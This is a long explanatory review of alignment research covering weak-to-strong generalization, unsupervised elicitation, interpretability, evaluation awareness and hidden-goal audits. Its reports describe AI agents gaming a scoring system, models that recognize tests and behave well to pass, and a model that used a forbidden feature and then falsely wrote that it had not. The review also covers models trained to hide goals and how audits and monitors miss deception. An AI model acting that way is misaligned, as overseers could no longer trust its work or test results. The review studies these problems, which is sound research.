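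| Reward modelling with ChatGPT data | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence loss reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement true, but the student gives it almost no chance of being true. Ordinary training pushes the student's estimate towards 100%. Giving equal weight to the supervisor's label and the student's own answer pushes the estimate only towards 50%, and giving more weight to the student's answer can keep it below 50%, so that the student still classifies the statement as false.

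The fifth of the performance gap that remained at a PGR of 0.8 represented more than a generation of progress. According to OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 trained in this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

Training through intermediate models is a small version of the Superalignment team's plan to have each generation of AI systems help align the next. It clearly improved results in chess, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

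### The result closest to RLHF

The reward modelling result bears most directly on the claim that RLHF cannot scale, because reward modelling is the second step of RLHF. A small model replaced the human rater and chose the better of two ChatGPT answers, and a larger model learned to predict the preferred answer from those choices. If the small model were right 60% of the time and the larger model's ceiling were 70%, a PGR of 0.1 would mean a reward model that was right 61% of the time.

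Burns and colleagues concluded that "naive" RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and that aligning such models would need qualitatively new techniques. They also reported that improving the results was tractable. The phrase "without further work" fits the 2023 survey's category of tractable problems at least as well as its category of fundamental ones.

The experiment was also somewhat more naive than RLHF as companies practise it. The students started from models trained only to predict text, whereas developers normally start a reward model from one already trained to imitate good answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The PGR rose when Burns and colleagues added an earlier training stage, in which the students learned from the text of the ChatGPT answers without seeing which ones people preferred. It reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped training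 at the best point, which they called cheating because finding that point required correct labels. Without this early stopping, training often went on too long. Where the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy rose and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors.

The "correct" labels in this task were human choices, so the experiment measured how well a strong model could recover people's preferences from a weak model's imitation of them. It could not show whether those preferences were right. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model had the same limitation. Human choices are also noisy, which probably keeps the ceiling low and the gap narrow. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step, so nobody knows how the weakly supervised reward models would have held up against a policy trained to exploit them.

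The paper is therefore decent evidence that the simplest version of RLHF loses a lot of performance when its supervisor is weak, but much weaker evidence about how much a well-engineered version would lose.

### Where people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. One is that a superhuman model might find human errors easier to copy than GPT-4 found a small model's errors. In their experiments, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may become very good at predicting what a person would say.

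Leike had already pointed out that a model could learn from ratings either to avoid bugs or only to avoid the bugs that people find. If the bank's engineer consistently overlooks double payments, the engineer's ratings fit the second lesson better, because it also accounts for the engineer's mistakes.

To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in words such as "I think this is correct", so that the strong model could copy it easily. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Nobody knows how closely human supervision of a superhuman model would resemble this case, but the good results on language tasks depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

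The other worry is that the models' training data may have contained the answers. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human discussion of science and ethics, so weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down. No such text exists for superhuman knowledge. One small experiment is mildly reassuring. When AlexNet, an old image-recognition system, supervised newer vision models pretrained on unlabeled images, the PGR was still around 0.5.

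People could have some advantages over a small model as supervisors. The model labels every example in one pass, but a person can take longer over a hard case, ask for help or decline to answer. Scalable oversight is meant to use these advantages, and the experiment leaves them out.

The experiment also leaves out deception. The supervisor finishes labelling before the student starts to learn, so the student cannot learn which answers fool the supervisor. Burns and colleagues assume that a model trained only to predict text will not already be pretending to be aligned. The experiment therefore tests only one of the three claims in "RLHF cannot scale", the claim that people will be unable to judge. Wen and colleagues' work on misled human students and Gao and colleagues' curves are better evidence about what happens once a policy starts to exploit its judge.

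### A measurement or a technique

Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a way to align AI systems. In a 2025 Alignment Forum discussion, *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, one answer was that the term describes a phenomenon and the research area that studies it. On this view, a technique would have to specify how people give labels and how the model uses them.

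Burns and colleagues present their weak-to-strong experiment as a way for researchers to compare many methods, including scalable oversight. In an appendix, they also list weak-to-strong techniques among the tools for aligning the first automated alignment researcher. For example, they suggest that people might train a superhuman model to report whether some code has a back door, and then use its reports to train other systems.

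Leike took the second view in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He wanted people to eventually replace the small models as supervisors, and he thought either weak-to-strong generalization or scalable oversight could solve the same problem alone if it worked perfectly. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes scalable oversight as making the supervisor stronger, and weak-to-strong methods as making better use of a supervisor who stays weak.

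It is also unclear whether the work is specific to alignment. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), the announcement of an online discussion, describes it as an approach to alignment "(and capabilities)", which seems right. Getting GPT-4 to solve chess puzzles from a weak player's moves improves its chess but doesn't make it safer. The work helps alignment if it draws out something like honesty or a judgement about safety from the model, but the 2023 experiments mostly used other tasks because those had known answers.

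Ordinary developers may be the first to benefit from weak-to-strong training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to label preference data for models 14 and 28 times as large. The small model learned from 30% of the human-labelled data and labelled the rest, and training gave more weight to the labels it was confident about. The large models were compared with a baseline that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. Averaged across four subjects, including baking and philosophy, they beat it 56.6% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 53.9% when trained on the human ones. The difference is small, and another model did the judging. Still, human feedback can be a poor signal simply because it is noisy, and a cheap model can filter out some of the noise. A company could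 want this method without believing that human judgement has any fundamental limit.

### Training without a supervisor

If labels only remind a model of what it already knows, it may not need a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic, with Burns and Leike among the co-authors. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together. It looks for the labels with the highest score

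U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the labels. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct, and α sets the balance between P and I.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the method picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on.

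One of the paper's illustrations uses two pairs of opposite statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code or the reverse. Logic rules out accepting both statements in a pair, but it still allows lying and cheating to be labeled the harmless options. The model assigns the opposite labels because of what it learned about harm from human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that methods like this are unsupervised only if one ignores the earlier training.

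Training on the model's own labels worked almost as well as training on correct labels, with 77.0% against 78.1% accuracy at checking mathematics solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on a test of common misconceptions. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels. Anthropic also trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model built from human labels and the other using one built from the model's own labels. They scored about the same on average, but the second did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Anthropic scored both with another of its reward models, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

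In one experiment, people really were weaker than the model at the task, which was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time whether it used correct labels or its own. If the annotators count as the weak supervisor, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 0.96.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, makes these numbers look less impressive. They found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the models' accuracy. In their own tests, the model was right about the blog posts 75% of the time with no examples, compared with 78% when given correct ones. By the same calculation, asking the question without examples would have given a PGR of about 0.83.

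They also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well on the other tasks. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between showing it no examples and showing it many correct ones. Correct labels did better when the training set grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, probably because the models were then learning something new. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on the chatbot task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%.

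Both groups agree that the method finds only ideas that are already prominent in the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, on which the method did no better than guessing. A model learns from people's feedback both what is correct and what those people want. It may learn to judge mathematics without raters and still have no way to guess that a customer likes short answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues therefore expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking how it interprets them.

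The more serious problem arises when the most prominent idea is the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that clearly asked them to sort political statements by accuracy, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. In another test, which mixed mathematics with political opinions, one method marked all the liberal opinions as correct when it should have been unsure about them. Methods also did badly at spotting malicious computer commands, often worse when most or all of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. No method was reliable on all of these problems.

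*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al.) did not test weak-to-strong methods, but it notes that they use similar confidence losses, which suggests a similar weakness. Encouraging a model to trust itself over its supervisor helps when the model is right, but it would also strengthen any misconception the model holds confidently.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

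In April 2026 Anthropic reported a far higher PGR on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task close to reward modelling. This was the main task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents instead of solving it themselves. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

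Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

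Giving each agent a different, loosely worded starting point helped a great deal. Without one, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Several of the successful methods used the student's own knowledge to choose which of the supervisor's labels to use. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better answers from worse ones, then trained mostly on labels that agreed with it. It also adjusted the student so that it preferred the same answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown. Another method estimated the supervisor's error rate on different kinds of example and relied on the student's predictions where the supervisor seemed unreliable.

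The human and AI scores are not quite comparable. The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by training the same model many times with different random settings, keeping the luckiest version and using it to train the next. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

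On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test data into tuning data, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

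The trials on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers took two of the agents' methods from the chatbot task and adjusted only their settings. The better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

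A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems showed a gain of only half a percentage point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers blame the way they asked Sonnet 4 for its own preferences, which gave signals too weak to correct the labels. They tried only one method and one way of asking, so the approach might still work on large models. But the evidence for a PGR near 1 comes from a single pair of small models, one eight times the size of the other, whereas OpenAI's pairs differed in computing power by a factor of up to ten million.

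### What a high or low PGR would imply

The formula for PGR can be rearranged to show how much a better supervisor is worth:

student = supervisor + PGR × (ceiling − supervisor)

If the PGR stays the same, each point of improvement in the supervisor raises the student's score by 1 − PGR points. Suppose people judge a task correctly 60% of the time, or 80% with AI assistance, and the ceiling is 95%. Assistance then raises the student from 63.5% to 81.5% if the PGR is 0.1, but only from 91.5% to 93.5% if the PGR is 0.9. The case for using critics and debate to train superhuman models therefore depends partly on the PGR being low. The PGR may also change with the supervisor, and on OpenAI's language tasks it was higher for better supervisors.

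A low PGR supports the claim that human feedback cannot scale, but only for the training method that produced it. OpenAI's 0.1 in reward modelling looked like a serious obstacle in 2023, but Anthropic reached 0.97 on a similar task with different models. Part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 probably reflects the unlimited scoring, though the best method's results on mathematics and coding suggest that better methods also contributed. A single low score is weak evidence for a fundamental limit when a few days of further work can raise it substantially.

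A high PGR would mean that OpenAI could not infer "current techniques will not scale" from "people cannot reliably supervise". If people still supplied the comparisons and developers changed only how the reward model learned from them, the result would arguably still be RLHF, and people's inability to judge hard tasks would be a tractable problem by the survey's definition. But some of the high scores came from methods that relied very little on the supervisor. Those scores show that the model was already capable of producing the answers, and they are weaker evidence that human feedback produced the results.

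Even a very accurate reward model could fail under optimization. Suppose it wrongly approves 6% of bad answers. If the errors are independent, a policy that tries 50 different bad answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the model approves. Reinforcement learning would then make such answers more common. Burns and colleagues list this problem among the questions they left open.

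Developers also can't calculate the PGR for the tasks that motivated the research, because measuring the ceiling requires correct labels. They would have to measure the PGR on tasks they can check and assume that the result holds on the rest. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail on those other tasks without anyone noticing, for example when a company uses it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss.

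## Anthropic's portfolio and the bet on interpretability

OpenAI justified its main bets by forecasting that people would become unable to judge what AI systems do. In its March 2023 strategy, "Core views on AI safety", Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and it spread its research across that range rather than commit to such a forecast.

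### Three scenarios

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, which relies partly on AI feedback, are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but enough focused research could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

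In the easier medium-difficulty scenarios, Anthropic expected to make a lot of progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI step by step. In the harder ones, it thought mechanistic interpretability was the most promising approach.

Anthropic wanted better ways to make AI systems safe and better ways to find out how safe they are. It expected each to be useful in every scenario, though for different reasons.

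| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Help developers build useful systems | May prevent a catastrophe | Their failure is evidence that the problem is unsolvable |
| Better ways to measure safety | Show that the systems are safe | Keep the remaining risk low | Help persuade others to stop |

Anthropic's claim about human feedback was correspondingly cautious. The company called the possibility that people could not provide the necessary feedback "a major concern" and thought the only solution would be some form of AI-assisted supervision. But it allowed that RLHF might be nearly enough, and it gave no probabilities for the three scenarios.

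### How the odds change the portfolio

An example with invented numbers shows how much weight such a laboratory should give to the chance that RLHF is enough. The laboratory has 100 researchers to divide between improving feedback training and interpretability. Each doubling of the researchers on a project adds a fixed number of points, so the tenth researcher adds more than the fiftieth.

| Points gained per doubling | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
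|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the easy scenario has a probability of 20%, the intermediate one 50% and the hard one 30%. A doubling of feedback training is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.6 points on average, and a doubling of interpretability is worth 5.0. With n researchers on feedback training, the total value is

2.6 log₂ n + 5.0 log₂ (100 − n)

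This is highest when one more researcher would add the same amount to either project, which happens when 2.6 / n = 5.0 / (100 − n), or n = 34.

Now let the easy scenario become likelier, while the other two keep their ratio of five to three.

| Probability of the easy scenario | Researchers on feedback training | Researchers on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 66 |
| 60% | 48 | 52 |
| 90% | 66 | 34 |

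Tripling the probability that existing methods are enough moves only 14 of the 100 researchers. One reason is that most of the points are at stake in the other two scenarios. Anthropic similarly observed that its work matters much less if catastrophe is unlikely anyway. If feedback training were worth 1 point in the easy scenario instead of 3, it would get 43 researchers even if that scenario had a 90% probability.

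The other reason is diminishing returns. If every researcher added the same amount, the laboratory should put all 100 researchers on one project, switching from interpretability to feedback training once the probability of the easy scenario passed about 64%. A judgment about RLHF therefore matters a lot to a laboratory that can run only one project, but less to one that can run several and expects diminishing returns from each.

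### Why look inside a model that passes every test

Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet", and it made the bet mainly to distinguish safe models from deceptive ones. It expected that if its work on oversight succeeded, its models would appear aligned even on very hard tests, including tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The models could then be safe, or they could be deceptive and good at recognizing what the testers wanted, in which case the world might be in one of the most pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic thought other methods had almost no chance of telling these cases apart, and that doing so with interpretability would be "merely very difficult".

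The bank would face this problem if its agent wrote good code only where it expected a review. Even perfect ratings of the reviewed code could not distinguish that agent from one that writes good code everywhere.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that safe models pass a set of tests 95% of the time and deceptive ones 90% of the time. Passing lowers the chance of deception only to 9.5%. Suppose also that a detector based on the model's internal activity flags 60% of deceptive models and 5% of safe ones. If its errors are unrelated to the test results, a flag raises the chance that a model that passed is deceptive to 56%, and no flag lowers it to about 4%.

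Interpretability would be needed even if human feedback worked well. If feedback improved, deceptive models would probably have to behave well on more tests, and testers would learn even less from a pass. If people could judge everything unaided, AI-assisted evaluation would lose much of its purpose, but interpretability would lose little.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also given reasons for interpretability research that are unrelated to the limits of raters. He argues that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) systematically instead of discovering them one by one. He also thinks it could let companies use AI in finance and other fields where a few mistakes can be very harmful, and where they now avoid AI because they cannot set firm limits on what it does.

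### Two laboratories with similar worries

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI helps show how much a laboratory's view of RLHF determines what it funds. In 2022 OpenAI was more definite than Anthropic about RLHF's limits, yet it said that its plan underemphasized interpretability and robustness and that the company was underinvested in both. Anthropic left open whether RLHF might be enough, but made interpretability one of its largest commitments. It published most of the company papers on interpretability that Delaney and colleagues counted.

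The two agreed on the need for AI-assisted oversight. The judgement about RLHF can explain that shared priority, but not why only one of them had invested heavily in interpretability.

Experience explains the difference better. Some of Anthropic's team had found understandable circuits in image-recognition models before they joined the company, and had since extended the approach to small language models, so they knew how to do the work and had reason to think it was feasible. In its admission, OpenAI was also describing what it had staffed so far, not necessarily what it thought best. In the next sentence it invited researchers in those areas to apply for jobs, and a year later its Superalignment team included interpretability in its programme. The difference in 2022 was therefore partly due to who was available to do the work.

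### Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Reverse-engineering a language model is hard partly because of superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many of them. For several years the most popular remedy was the sparse autoencoder. When a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum

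h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

in which nearly all the weights are zero. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, and they try to name it by looking at the texts that give it a large weight.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the company's open model Gemma 2, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. They expected detectors built from a few recognizable concepts to transfer well because such detectors would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

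The simplest method, a linear probe, performed best and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar disguises. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, without identifying concepts. A detector based on a single concept from the sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 concepts did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new set. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the autoencoder seems to have lost information about harmful intent.

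The autoencoder did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched results of this kind with simple methods too. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

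These results count against one way of reading a model's internals and in favour of another, the linear probe. A linear probe takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples of what it should find, so it is less suited to detecting a danger that nobody has thought of.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that the team's researchers had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering because they were disappointed by their own and others' progress. They recommended picking a measurable task, trying the simplest method first, and judging interpretability by whether it beats that method. They still regarded reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not want everyone to abandon it. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it would change direction if other work looked more promising, so under its own policy it should take this kind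 of evidence into account.

### Models that recognize tests

The Google DeepMind team's leading example of useful work came from Anthropic, and it closely matches the 2023 argument. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations for two contrasting prompts to get a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%.

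A perfect score was therefore consistent with two explanations, and an intervention inside the model helped to separate them. The intervention required little understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind points out that researchers have to check that such an intervention suppresses awareness of the test and does not just disturb the model in some other way.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the measure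 of success is

1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Initial training on text summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true, and they often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes that recur across neighbouring words than on single claims, and they check important findings by other methods.

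Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined descriptions at 50 random points in each response for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. Such signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never said it suspected this. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use by consenting users.

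Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. The measure rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of testing, fell when they pushed them in the opposite direction, and tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. The measure is only relative. In one blackmail test, it registered awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, because most of the 50 points fell outside the passage where the model expressed it.

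Later models appear to recognize tests more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognized a test without saying so, and that its internals represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it was taking them.

In the newest figures, from November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge found that in 43% of them the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says very little about the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. The objection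 seems fair, because the 43% would be a minor issue if the model behaved almost identically when it didn't suspect a test, but would make the audit nearly worthless if it behaved much worse. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was so informative because it estimated that difference.

### Finding a hidden goal

Detecting that a model suspects it is being tested is easier than identifying its goal. To practise identifying goals, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model in 2025 and had other researchers, who did not know its goal, try to discover it. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Marks's team judged auditing methods by how much they helped researchers identify the goal.

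The model's hidden goal was to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as scoring responses lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide its reason for doing so.

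Interpretability tools could help auditors find the model's hidden goal, but mainly by leading them to the training documents that revealed it. In a later experiment, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained without those documents. This is a serious limitation, because a real model's hidden goal might not come from any identifiable set of documents.

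Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with their new method, which they trained only on general data. Their AI auditor could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations, and it succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviours. Anthropic reports that it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

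This is real progress on a difficult version of the task, but the auditor still misses the goal more than four times in five. If ten audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, though somebody would still have to recognize the right report among the ten. The researchers also had a head start, because they read the activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had located the relevant concept. When they read a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. Auditors of a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

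A broader comparison is less favourable to interpretability. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to find out which tools help across many kinds of misbehaviour. They built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

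With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It did not look inside the model at all. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, without the usual chat format. Among tools that read or altered activations, the results depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
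- On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference.
- One tool, which tried to push the model towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Marks and colleagues' model had also learned about its biases from documents, so the results on it may overstate how well the same tools would work on other models. *AuditBench* did not include the new method of describing activations in words, and its investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A stronger investigator might do better.

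### How much confidence inspection can give

Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the negative results, once thought interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive system can easily fake its behaviour, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda thinks people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the strict standard they apply to behavioural tests. Existing tools leave errors in every reconstruction, and researchers who find no sign of deception cannot easily show that they didn't miss it.

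He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to reach that level for superintelligence without a breakthrough, though he accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might produce one. Until then, he recommends combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, which provides evidence with different errors from those of behavioural tests. For early powerful systems, he would probably start by monitoring their written reasoning.

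Nanda's argument weakens the most ambitious version of Anthropic's bet, that inspecting a model can provide strong guarantees of its safety. It weakens the narrower aim of distinguishing a safe model from one that only passes tests less. In the earlier example, a detector that missed 40% of deceptive models was still much more informative than another pass on a behavioural test. But a model it cleared still had a 4% chance of being deceptive, which would be far too high for a system able to cause a catastrophe.

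Anthropic also hoped to use such evidence to persuade others to stop if safety proved unsolvable. A commenter on Nanda's essay doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince many people who had not seen the model misbehave. Another commenter thinks it could, for example if a model's internals showed it working through bioengineering while it wrote a cake recipe. The new plain-English descriptions may be easier to explain to a government than a list of dictionary directions, but they tend to include invented details, which a sceptic could easily point out.

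Some researchers think the practical turn has its own drawbacks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat behavioural methods that take fewer resources on every task, only work that does so will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. It criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the description may be false.

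The work has nevertheless had uses that do not depend on any theory of deception. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its activations showed that it was treating the user as a foreign speaker, which led Anthropic to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming feature that its instructions forbade and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions indicated that it was trying to mislead whatever graded the task. A company that trained models on human or automated ratings would want to know about such behavior even if its raters were excellent.

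The oversight and interpretability bets may also be converging. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), from the research group Transluce, proposes training an AI assistant to answer questions about another model, such as whether it deliberately does worse on tests. The assistant would learn by predicting the results of many experiments that change the model's prompts or activations. A person could then check the assistant's answer by running the code for an experiment. The assistant is still a plan, but it would be a tool for scalable oversight that relied partly on interpretability.

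### When help in one scenario does harm in another

In safety research, unlike in a financial portfolio, one failed bet may reduce the value of the others. Better feedback training makes models more useful, and studying the most capable models requires somebody to build them. This does little harm in the easy scenario but may bring a catastrophe closer in the hard one.

Suppose that in the earlier example, each doubling of the researchers on feedback training subtracts 4 points in the hard scenario, because it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. With a 30% chance of that scenario, the best number of researchers on feedback training falls from 34 to 22. If each doubling subtracts 9 points, the laboratory should not do the work at all. The best number therefore depends on the size of a harm that nobody has measured, and a company that sells AI models has an incentive to underestimate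 it.

Anthropic acknowledged the tradeoff in 2023. It argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that debate and Constitutional AI work only with large models. It also argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models, so safety researchers who stay far behind the leading companies could not produce it. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 until the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. It defended RLHF as a foundation for Constitutional AI and for its later work on debate.

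These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to powerful models, but weaker reasons for a company to help advance the frontier, because they do not show that what the company learns outweighs the effect on competitors. The reply also depends on someone recognizing the hard scenario in time. Anthropic warned that signs of it might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario unless it had enough evidence otherwise.

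Anthropic's assessment has since become somewhat less favourable. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. On September 1, Anthropic wrote that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so in this case the warning came from the models' behaviour.

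## Treating oversight as a problem of cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both planned for a time when people could no longer judge what AI systems do. In July 2024 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that cost is the more central problem. People could usually judge any single action, he wrote, but don't have time to judge them all. A developer is then limited by how much judgement it can pay for per action. A reply to the essay adds that reviewers only need to know how good the proposed action is, not what the best possible action would be.

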